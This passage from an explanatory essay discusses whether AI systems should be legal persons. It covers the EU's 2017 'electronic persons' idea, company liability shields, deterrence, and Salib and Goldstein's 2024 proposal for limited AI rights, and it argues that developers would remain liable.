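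In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Supporters thought this would give victims a clear defendant when several companies had contributed to a harm and none was obviously at fault. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year, and the Commission did not adopt it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

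An AI system without money cannot compensate anybody. If its owner has to fund it, a court could reach the same money by holding the owner liable or requiring insurance, without making the AI a legal person. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that AI personhood could also shield companies from liability. A company could put a risky agent into a legal entity with few assets and leave victims to sue that entity. Companies already use subsidiaries this way, and courts are often reluctant to hold the parent company liable.

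A fine deters a company because its owners and managers lose money or their jobs. Deleting an AI model or taking away its funds would deter the model only if it took that prospect into account. Otherwise, the punishment would only prevent further harm from that copy.

In 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein gave a newer argument for limited legal rights. They proposed letting advanced AI systems with their own goals make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them, because systems with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with people. Victims could also collect damages from systems that earned and controlled their own money. The proposal assumes that the systems would have stable goals and respond to incentives, so it fits the refund agent poorly. Even if a system met those conditions, the proposal would not require courts to release its developer from liability,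 just as an employee's ability to pay damages does not release the employer.
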